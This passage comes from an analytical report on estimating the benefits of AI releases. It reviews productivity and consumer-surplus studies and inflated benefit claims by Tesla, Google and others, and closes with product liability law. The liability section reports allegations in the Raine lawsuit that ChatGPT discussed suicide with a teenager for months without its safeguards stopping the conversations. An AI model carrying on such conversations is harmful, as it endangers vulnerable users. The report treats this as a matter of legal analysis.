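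The estimate also covers all AI tools together. Someone who would want $500 to give up all of them might give up one for almost nothing if the others stayed available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant differences between the values reported by users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they suspect that the average user can easily replace one tool with another. The OpenRouter evidence suggested instead that many customers stay with one company's models. Both could be true, since a firm with software built around a model has more to lose by switching than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

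Consumer surplus comes closer to measuring welfare than any measure of output, but it counts only users' own gains. A fraudster who would want $500 to give up AI adds as much to the total as a teacher who would want the same amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out harms to other people, as well as benefits to them such as faster scientific discovery.

### Developers' projections and national statistics

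Developers have made much broader claims about productivity. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without its help. From these estimates, the company calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. Output per hour would then be about 20% higher after ten years than otherwise.

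One weakness of this method is that Claude was judging its own usefulness. The conversations also don't record how long people spend checking the results. If Claude cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, it appears to save 80% of the time, but 30 minutes of checking would reduce the saving to 47%. The projection also assumes that businesses will adopt AI widely over the decade.

Official figures can't yet settle how much users gain from generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that statistics on output and productivity didn't fully reflect its effects. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), an outside forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, combines the effects on individual tasks with an adoption schedule based on earlier technologies, but warns that new data could change its estimates significantly. Even if national productivity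 rose quickly, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise came from AI, and almost impossible to credit part of it to one model.

### Why the benefits may be larger than they look

Some of these studies probably miss real gains. National output mostly counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that helps someone understand a lease adds almost nothing to it. Measures of speed also miss improvements in quality. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of trials and field experiments from the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that large productivity gains often came with better work.

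Businesses also need time to learn how to use a new technology. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the Danish results to the 1980s, when computers spread quickly but productivity statistics barely moved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of that difference may be because productive programmers use AI more, but a study done while most people still use it lightly could miss much of the benefit.

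But slow adoption is a weaker argument for an individual release. If customers need ten months to get the full benefit of a model and a better one replaces it after six, they never get the full benefit of the first, though some of what they learn may carry over to the second. A developer also can't work out how much benefit to add just from the chance that a study missed some. If it thinks its customers gain more than the studies found, it can measure the gains it thinks are missing.

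### What can a study show about one release?

Suppose again that the clinics and the software company get $5.5 million a year from an existing model and would get $6.1 million from its successor. A perfect study comparing the successor with no assistant would find a benefit of $6.1 million, about ten times the $600,000 that the release adds. Most of the studies above compare using an assistant with using none.

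| Study | Comparison | Evidence about a single release |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Programmers before and after they adopt AI tools | Bigger effect on commits after one release |
| He and colleagues | Programmers with and without AI at one company | No clear extra gain after three releases |
| METR's trials | Tasks with and without AI | None directly |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians with and without a GPT-4o adviser | Value of one model compared with none |
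| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | None |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Keeping or losing all AI tools for a month | None |

Only the two software studies tested whether a new model improved on an old one, and they got different results. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on commits held steady while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after the company released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues found no such rise among early users of a 2022 autocomplete tool whose underlying model didn't change, which suggests that the new model caused the rise.

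By contrast, He and colleagues found that after the release of Opus 4.5 or either of two other models, programmers who used AI gained no significant advantage over those who didn't. But only 36 programmers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a reliable comparison. A new model could also have helped both groups, for example by improving the automatic code reviews. The rise that Demirer and colleagues saw is more convincing, but it was in commits, which grow much faster than finished software.

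Consumer surveys can't isolate the effect of a single release either. The average value per user grew by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, while several companies released better models. In a July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average had since fallen slightly and that the recent growth in total surplus came from new users. A developer therefore can't assume that every new model makes users better off, though the decline doesn't show that the models released that spring were worthless.

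A developer could get direct evidence by choosing at random which customers receive a new model first and comparing them with customers who still have the old one. The main difficulty is sample size, because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. If 100 doctors were enough to detect the benefit of having any assistant, it would take roughly 10,000 to detect an improvement between models that was one tenth as large. A developer with millions of users could measure time savings this way, but would struggle to measure effects on deaths or hospitalisations. Developers already stage some releases for safety reasons, and assigning some of the early places at random among approved customers would take little extra effort.

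## Which claims of user benefit turned out to be inflated?

Few benefit claims rest on a randomised trial. More often, a company or a regulator publishes one impressive figure, and other people repeat it without seeing the data. Several of these figures proved unreliable when someone checked them. The US road-safety regulator reported that Tesla crashes fell by almost 40% after the cars got automatic steering, but its calculation left out many of the miles the cars drove without it. Google based its claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% on a consulting firm's experience with its clients. MIT disowned a celebrated paper on how much AI speeds up the discovery of new materials.

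These cases became known because the claims failed, so they show how such claims go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do. Some companies made false claims about what a product could do. Others had a product that worked but exaggerated how much it benefited society. A developer's risk-benefit determination is more likely to make this second mistake.

### Tesla's 40%

In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla drove under a truck with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and found no defect. In January 2017, it also reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags went off had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's view that Autopilot was preventing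 accidents and even saving lives. Musk tweeted the figure the same day. Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot.

Six weeks later, NHTSA called its comparison "cursory" and said it hadn't assessed whether Autosteer worked, or whether it was on when the cars crashed (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had only wanted to see whether the crash rate had gone up, which might have called for further investigation.

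NHTSA hadn't published the crash and mileage counts behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017 and had to sue because the agency thought releasing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. The data arrived 641 days after the request. The table below uses the counts in the company's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

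| Mileage records | Vehicles | Crashes before Autosteer | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap around the installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Nothing before the installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Autosteer assumed from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
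| All vehicles, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

NHTSA divided total crashes by total miles. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 after it (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

The mistake is in the denominator, the number of miles driven. Nobody had recorded how far the 14,260 cars in the third row had driven before they got Autosteer. NHTSA counted their 15 earlier crashes but treated the unknown mileage as zero. For the 8,881 cars in the second row, Tesla had odometer readings from some time before and after the installation. The cars drove about 59 million miles between those readings, and NHTSA counted none of those miles. Leaving out miles made both crash rates too high, but it distorted the rate before Autosteer more because that rate was based on far fewer miles.

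Among only the cars in the first two rows, the rate falls from 1.05 to 0.94, a drop of 11%. A rough correction that splits the missing 59 million miles evenly between the periods before and after installation gives rates of 0.72 and 0.75, which removes the drop entirely. The even split is only an assumption, but it shows how much the 40% figure depended on leaving those miles out.

In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21. This doesn't show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. These were only 13% of the cars, and Quality Control Systems Corp. said it couldn't vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, which is strange. Cars wrecked before Autosteer became available would also be missing from the data, so the earlier crash rate may be too low.

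Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, thought Autosteer might make little or no difference, according to a message quoted in Morgan (2019), *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*. Insurance records suggest a modest benefit. Owners with Autopilot made 13% fewer claims for collision damage to their own cars, but the insurers' research institute IIHS (2018) reports that the added benefit was limited to those claims.

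Tesla replied that the data covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven with Autopilot on, and that NHTSA had found no defect. Neither point supports the 40% figure, which Tesla had cited when the data were just as limited. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, was more sympathetic to the regulator, telling Insurance Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done a quick calculation that "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended".

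### Ten times safer than a human

Tesla later made a bolder claim. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced system that still needs driver supervision, was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that one mismatch had inflated this figure threefold. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which airbags went off, but for other cars it counted every crash in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

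Suppose ordinary cars have a crash that requires a tow truck every 0.5 million miles and one that sets off airbags every 1.5 million miles, while Teslas have an airbag crash every 5 million miles. Tesla's method would make its cars look ten times safer, because it compares their airbag crashes with other cars' tow-truck crashes. A fair comparison, using airbag crashes for both, would make them look 3.3 times safer. In the real data, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between airbag crashes as other cars.

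Even the factor of three is probably too high. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have features such as automatic emergency braking. People use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and they tend to switch such systems off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas the government's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Because a person supervises FSD, the comparison is between people with the system and people without it. In November 2025, Tesla stopped including the older Autopilot data and reduced its claim to seven times safer, but it still compared crashes that set off airbags with crashes that required a tow truck.

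Tesla also projected that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year. The projection assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each one is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

Tesla presented these figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands as well as to buyers, according to Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026). It is unclear how much the regulators relied on them. Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year of testing and said that it doesn't base decisions on marketing claims. When Tesla owners wrote to a Norwegian official citing the company's statistics, the official replied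 that these were hard to compare with official ones. Greece's regulators cited safety data from across the Atlantic when they announced plans to allow FSD, but didn't specify whose data it was. By October, Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) judged that Tesla's pressure on Europe was working.

American regulators would struggle to check the claims themselves because, nine years after the 40% figure, NHTSA still lacked the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates. In a June 2026 letter to the agency, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators complained that it collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive.

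### Will AI cut more emissions than it causes?

Technology companies often defend the large amount of electricity AI data centres use by saying that AI will help others cut more emissions than it produces. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined 154 claims of climate benefits in eight sources, including publications by Google, Microsoft and the International Energy Agency (IEA). Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, while 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited nothing.

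One of the most widely repeated claims was Google's statement that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. The claim also appeared in academic papers and Google's own sustainability talks, and Google used it again in April 2025 in a policy proposal aimed at the EU.

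Some of the IEA's references were no better. It cited a cost-estimation company's website, which offered no evidence, for a claim that AI can avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction. It also cited a website with no named authors for a 5% fuel saving at a cruise line.

Google's figures for its rooftop solar tool have a different problem. The tool uses AI to estimate how much solar power a roof could generate. Google said in its 2025 environmental report that the tool would help its partners reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the tool's own emissions. But that is the total saving from all the panels on those roofs, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. Under the avoided-emissions rules for products such as heat pumps, Google would have to subtract those panels' savings.

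If the tool was responsible for 1% of the saving, it would have saved 60,000 tonnes, still 60 times its own emissions. The tool may be very good for the climate, but it would make up for much less of Google's other emissions than a reader of the original figure might think.

Joshi's main complaint is that the companies treat very different technologies as one. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned older or narrower kinds of AI, such as wind forecasting and the analysis of satellite images, which use far less electricity than chatbots. Only four concerned general-purpose tools like ChatGPT or Copilot. One was Microsoft's statement, under a heading about the "sustainability workforce", that its programming assistant helps people write code up to 55% faster, though faster coding reduces emissions only if the code itself reduces them.

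A developer can't justify releasing a new chatbot by citing the emissions that someone else's wind forecasts prevent, because those forecasts would continue without the chatbot.

Joshi's analysis has weaknesses too. Campaign groups commissioned it. It counts chatbots trained only on climate reports as "traditional" AI, which makes the split look a little sharper. More importantly, Joshi graded the evidence cited for each written claim but not the modelling behind the largest estimates. The analysis can therefore show that companies supported their claims badly, but not that the estimates are wrong. Joshi acknowledges that many of the examples include real, measured reductions.

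The industry's best answer is the IEA's projection that widespread use of AI in the energy sector could save far more emissions than data centres produce, though this depends heavily on governments and companies creating the right conditions. Google defended its method in response to Joshi's analysis, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA didn't respond, according to *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a Guardian article reposted on e-mc2.gr.

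### The materials paper

In late 2024, an MIT doctoral student released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to offer the evidence that most benefit claims lack. It described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more new product prototypes. The claimed gain shrank closer to the final product, as it did in the studies of programmers, but much of it remained.

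The figures spread before any journal had published the paper. *Nature* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered them, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the tool worked and how the company had achieved such gains. The economists couldn't resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May, after the student had left the university, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

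MIT, citing privacy rules, didn't explain what was wrong with the data. Its announcement therefore shows only that the paper isn't evidence for or against AI's usefulness in finding materials. Anyone who had used the 44% figure in an estimate of AI's benefits had to remove it.

A reader with a good checklist could have believed the paper's numbers, because they had denominators, a comparison group and real outcomes. But no outsider had seen the data or could identify the company. An outsider with the right technical knowledge raised the alarm by asking basic questions about the laboratory. A developer's figures on its customers have the same weakness if the developer keeps both the data and the customers' names secret.

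### False claims to customers

Consumer-protection agencies have acted against several smaller AI companies. These cases are about what a product can do, rather than how much good it does.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, without admitting liability.

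Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than a coin toss. Workado told customers it had trained the tool on a wide range of writing, but the underlying model was trained only on academic text. The FTC's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

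At least four large Texas hospitals used Pieces Technologies' software to summarise patients' records. The company advertised that the software's rate of "severe hallucinations", or serious false statements, was less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by the figure, but agreed in 2024 to disclose what any such measures mean and how it calculates them.

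That last requirement is useful because a rate means little without its unit. If each summary contains ten statements, one error per 100,000 statements is about one error per 10,000 summaries. A hospital that took the rate to be per summary would expect only a tenth of the actual errors.

A product can benefit people even when its maker has made false claims about its performance. DoNotPay may have helped some people contest a parking ticket, even if it couldn't replace a lawyer. Google's solar tool, on the other hand, can work exactly as advertised while the claimed social benefit is far too high. An agency that catches false performance claims will often miss inflated claims of social benefit, because it checks whether a company misled its buyers, not whether the public gained what the company said it would.

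Agencies also act selectively, and usually after people have bought the product, unlike the licensing bodies that examine claims of benefit beforehand. According to the senators' letter, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. But Carrier Management reported in May 2026 that the FTC had brought no enforcement action against Tesla, and the FTC declined to comment on the company's safety statistics.

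### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless robotaxis in 11 American metropolitan areas. Its safety claims are much easier to check than Tesla's. Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the roads its cars use. It compares crashes of the same type, for example those in which an airbag deployed. It also points out weaknesses in its data and publishes peer-reviewed studies with outside researchers. John Scanlon, a safety researcher at the company, told Reuters, "You need very specific research questions and very specific conclusions."

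In one of these papers, from 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, the cars had 92% fewer liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's own staff took part in both studies, but the insurance data are a partial check, since other drivers and pedestrians have a strong reason to file a claim when a robotaxi hurts them.

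Outside researchers are less willing to accept the broader conclusions people draw from such numbers. Zipper (2026), a transport writer, disputes the company's statement that its cars are "already making roads safer" and the *Economist*'s conclusion that robotaxis are almost certainly saving lives. Zipper points out that such claims imply that regulations that slow the cars' rollout are killing people.

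Lives saved are the hardest benefit to establish. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A company with no deaths over that distance could be far safer than human drivers or just lucky. Waymo's cars have driven much further since, but nobody can work out precisely how many lives the company has saved from a lower injury rate alone.

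The total benefit also depends on how passengers would have traveled otherwise. Suppose human drivers injure one person per million miles and robotaxis injure 0.2. Over 100 million miles, robotaxis then injure 20 people. If every ride replaces a car trip of the same length, they prevent 80 injuries. But suppose only a fifth of the miles replace human driving, and the rest are empty trips or rides that people would otherwise have taken by train. Human drivers would then also have injured about 20 people, so the robotaxis provide almost no net safety benefit. Waymo's comparison can therefore be accurate for its cars without showing how much safer they make a city.

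Crash data leave out some harms. The Office of Senator Markey cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, an incident that would not appear in a table of collisions. These gaps are reasons to add measurements, and Waymo's method lets readers see where they are needed.

### Five recurring errors

The inflated claims rest on a small number of mistakes.

| Error | Example | Missing information |
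|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit presented as incremental | Google's 6 million tonnes from solar panels | Panels that people installed because of the tool |
| Usage or activity presented as an outcome | Faster programming as a climate benefit | Change in emissions |
| Projection presented as a result | Tesla's 32,000 lives | Deaths prevented so far |
| Selected successes | Tesla's robotaxi displays | Performance on ordinary roads |
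| Missing or mismatched denominators | NHTSA's 40% | Miles driven before Autosteer |

The robotaxi displays were real successes but still misleading. Former employees told Reuters that before Tesla demonstrated its Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the prototypes along the route every night for weeks and spent hundreds of hours labelling its kerbs and road markings. The cars did drive themselves, but the display was no evidence for Musk's long-standing claim that Tesla's system would work anywhere without such local preparation.

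These errors multiply when a claim contains more than one. Suppose the successor to the model in the clinic example would save 100 clinics $9.6 million worth of doctors' time a year. The existing model saves $9 million at the same cost, so the incremental benefit is $600,000. If the developer surveys only the ten most enthusiastic clinics, which answer honestly but save twice the average, and extrapolates their savings to all 100, it gets $19.2 million. If it also forgets to subtract the $9 million the existing model already saves, it overstates the benefit of the release by a factor of 32.

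## How does product liability law count a product's usefulness?

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, and American courts have used it for about sixty years to compare products' usefulness with their dangers. A company that exaggerates its product's benefits in a report may never have to show anyone the data, but in a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers can usually demand the data, and a jury decides what to believe.

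Most courts now consider whether a safer version of the product would have been worth its cost, so they don't count benefits that both versions would provide. Total benefits matter more for prescription drugs, and they could matter in California's suit against OpenAI, which isn't a product liability case. No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI model's benefits excuse a missing safeguard.

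### Wade's factors and Barker's loader

In 1973, the law professor John Wade listed seven factors for judging whether a product is too dangerous to sell as designed:

- its usefulness to the user and to the public as a whole
- how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive
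- whether users could avoid the danger by being careful
- whether users would probably know about the danger
- whether the manufacturer could spread the cost of injuries through prices or insurance

This is the risk-utility test in its broadest form. The first factor even includes external benefits, such as the infections that an early tuberculosis diagnosis prevents. But Wade didn't weight the factors. Viscusi (1990) considers many of the traditional factors legitimate but finds that they don't provide a framework for consistent judgments. For example, if a machine is extremely useful and its missing guard would have cost $20, the list doesn't settle which fact should decide the case.

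In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California drew on Wade's work. In 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, and was using it on sloping ground. When the load of lumber seemed to tip, Barker jumped off and a falling piece hit him. His expert said the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that reach down to the ground and steady the machine. The manufacturer's experts said the loader didn't need outriggers on suitable ground, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape.

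The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had misstated the law. Under the court's new rule, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits don't outweigh its risks. For the second test, the court suggested that juries consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and the consumer. These factors mostly concern the safer design the manufacturer didn't use, rather than how useful loaders are.

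The court also held that once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because the manufacturer knows much more about the possible designs and their costs. The rule protects bystanders as well as users. If this rule applied to an AI developer that could show only that many people had tried its model, and not what they gained, the missing evidence would count against the developer.

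### What a safer design would have cost

Most states require more from the injured person. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, isn't binding but has influenced many courts. To show that a design is defective under section 2(b), the injured person has to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe".

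Twerski and Henderson (2009) reviewed the law state by state in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* and found that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the injured person has plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative design. They wrote the Restatement's rule, so they were partly defending their own work. Critics object that requiring such technical evidence unfairly burdens injured people. Clune (2024) argues that jurors can judge even complex designs by what consumers expect, and that restricting this test defeats the purpose of product liability, which was to help people who couldn't win a negligence case.

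Under an official comment on section 2(b), courts may consider how an alternative design would affect production costs, how long the product lasts, how easy it is to repair, how it looks, and how much choice consumers have. They may not consider how liability would affect a company's earnings or employment in its industry. A developer defending the lack of a filter could therefore argue that the filter would cost $1 million a year to run or would block legitimate requests from clinics, but not that losing the case would hurt its shareholders or force it to lay off engineers.

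Ford's handling of the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, shows how badly a company can misjudge how to weigh costs against injuries. White's *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* quotes a court's account of the evidence, according to which Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank could expose people to serious injury in a collision at 20 to 30 miles per hour. Ford could have corrected the design at minimal cost but delayed doing so after balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The court treated that decision as evidence of conscious disregard for safety. Courts also weigh costs against injuries, so the weighing alone can't have been the problem. A developer that writes a risk-benefit determination should still expect a jury to read it.

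### Why large benefits don't excuse a missing safeguard

In *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, the law professor David Owen surveyed recent appeal rulings and found that judges generally described the test as balancing a product's risks against its utility. That sounds like an instruction to weigh everything good about the product against everything bad, a test Owen calls incorrect. Juries ordinarily weigh the costs and benefits of the particular feature that the manufacturer left out, as judges intend them to.

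To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the loader saves its owner $100,000 over its working life. Without outriggers, it has a 1 in 500 chance of an accident that costs $3 million, for an expected loss of $6,000. Outriggers would reduce the chance to 1 in 2,500 and the expected loss to $1,200. They would cost $2,000, including the time workers spend setting them up.

| Comparison | Benefit | Cost | Result |
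|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loader | $100,000 saved for the owner | $6,000 in expected injuries | Loader passes |
| Missing outriggers | $4,800 in injuries prevented | $2,000 for the outriggers | Design is defective |

Let U be the loader's usefulness, R the expected loss from accidents, r the part of that loss that outriggers would prevent, and C their full cost. The net benefit is U − R without outriggers and U − C − (R − r) with them. The difference is r − C, which doesn't depend on U, so a loader ten times as useful would need its outriggers just as much. In the earlier example, the same comparison favoured a three-month wait over never adding the safeguard.

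One lawsuit against OpenAI shows how this could work for AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him over several months, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations. Their proposed alternative design would end such conversations automatically. They note that ChatGPT already refused some other requests, such as those for copyrighted text.

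If a jury weighed the whole product, the parents would have to argue that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh all the good it does. But if the jury weighs only the missing safeguard, nearly all of that good is irrelevant, because a version of ChatGPT that ends conversations about suicide plans can still explain algebra and write code.

Only the benefits that the safeguard would destroy would still be relevant. Suppose the safeguard would cost $10 million a year to run and would wrongly end a million conversations, each worth $5 to the user, for a total cost of $15 million. If it prevented five deaths and the jury valued each life at $13 million, its benefit would be $65 million, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. But if ending conversations also left some people in distress with nobody to talk to, and four of them died as a result, the safeguard would prevent a net total of one death, and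 its $13 million benefit would be less than its cost. OpenAI's most relevant evidence of benefit would therefore come from people whom ChatGPT had helped through a crisis, even if they are a tiny fraction of its users.

Twerski and Henderson describe the case of James Mikolajczyk, who suffered a fatal head injury when a drunk driver hit his car from behind and his seat gave way. Ford and Mazda presented evidence that a yielding seat is safer overall than a rigid one, and one of their experts said that the yielding seat might have protected the passenger in the back. The Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 2008 that a jury should weigh such evidence if either side presents it. So benefits to other people can count if the alternative design would have sacrificed them.

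### When the alternative is a different product

A manufacturer can also reply that the proposed alternative is a different product, not a safer version of its own. A New York court dismissed a claim that ordinary cigarettes were defective because the company could have sold "light" ones. The court reasoned that light cigarettes weren't a substitute. Beer without alcohol would also be safer, but useless to most people who want beer. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never declared a whole category of products defective because its total risks exceeded its total benefits. Courts leave that decision to legislatures. A comment in the Restatement allows a rare exception for extremely dangerous products with almost no social value, but no court relied on it to condemn a category in the rule's first ten years.

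This will matter for AI companions. If a grieving family argues that a chatbot should never have imitated a human friend, the company can answer that the product's purpose is to imitate a friend. The company would find it harder to use that answer against an age check, because adults would still get the same companion.

The narrow test works well for choosing safeguards, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all. Suppose a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and no known safeguard reliably prevents this. An injured bystander might struggle to propose a reasonable alternative design, unless the court accepted removing the dangerous knowledge or restricting access to the model as one. The developer could then win because the danger was unavoidable, even though this is the kind of release where the total benefits and total risks most need weighing.

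### Why drugs get more credit

Some products are dangerous in any form but clearly worth having. Comment k of the earlier Restatement used the example of the rabies vaccine, which often had severe side effects at the time. Because untreated rabies is almost always fatal, the comment concluded that selling the vaccine was fully justified if the manufacturer prepared it properly and warned of the danger. California later went further and exempted prescription drugs in general from strict liability for design.

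Section 6(c) of the newer Restatement extends the idea to all prescription drugs and medical devices. A drug's design is defective only if its risks are so great compared with its therapeutic benefits that reasonable doctors who knew about both wouldn't prescribe it for any class of patients. Thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, would pass this test because doctors now prescribe it under strict controls for a complication of leprosy and a type of blood cancer. A manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn pregnant women.

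Under section 6(c), a drug's benefits to one group of patients protect its maker from liability for the drug's design, even if the drug may seriously injure another group. This is the nearest equivalent in American product law to the balance that Anthropic describes, but Nebraska's highest court rejected the section in 2000, and critics say that almost no drug could fail its test.

The reasons for the prescription drug exception mostly don't apply to AI developers. A chemist often can't remove a drug's side effect without losing the drug's benefits, while a developer can add or adjust a filter after release. A regulator approves each new drug and a doctor decides who gets it, but nobody in a doctor's role decides who uses ChatGPT. The closest parallel is a release to trusted partners, such as that of Mythos 5. Even that comparison is weak, because a patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope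 of its benefits, while someone whose water supply depends on a vulnerable computer hasn't chosen to accept the release's risks.

### Dynamite and value to the community

A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. American law calls such work an abnormally dangerous activity. Liability for it is fully strict, because the injured person doesn't need to identify a defect or a better method.

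An activity's benefits used to affect whether it qualified for strict liability. The Second Restatement listed six factors, including how far an activity's danger outweighed its value to the community. For example, courts might treat a cement plant as normal, despite its harmful dust, in a town that depended on making cement. The Third Restatement dropped this factor. An activity now qualifies if it isn't in common usage and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. In practice, most courts focus on unusual and distinctively dangerous uses of land, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*.

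Dropping the factor makes sense because strict liability doesn't ban anything. If an activity is worth more than the harm it does, the people who profit from it can compensate the victims and carry on. In the clinic example, ten software companies and their clinics would gain $55 million a year from a release that causes an expected loss of $20 million. The developer earns only $10 million from these customers, so it would have to charge them more to cover the loss, but they could afford it. (Whether a liable developer should pay less because outsiders benefited too is a separate question.)

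Popularity still has some influence because courts consider whether an activity is in common usage. Only a few companies transmit electricity or pipe gas, but the Third Restatement treats both as common because they reach most homes. An AI developer could argue that chatbots are just as familiar. A bystander could reply that the relevant activity is training and testing models with dangerous abilities, which very few companies do. The result may depend on how narrowly a court describes the activity, much as design cases depend on how narrowly it describes the benefit.

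### What Europeans can expect

European law starts from safety rather than from weighing a product's risks against its benefits. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Courts must consider factors such as foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, cybersecurity requirements and the needs of its intended users, but the directive doesn't list usefulness as a factor.

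The list isn't exhaustive, though, and what people can expect depends partly on what a product is for. People don't expect chemotherapy to be as safe as a cough sweet. The directive also makes a defect easier to prove than section 2(b) does. An injured person doesn't have to present an alternative design, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

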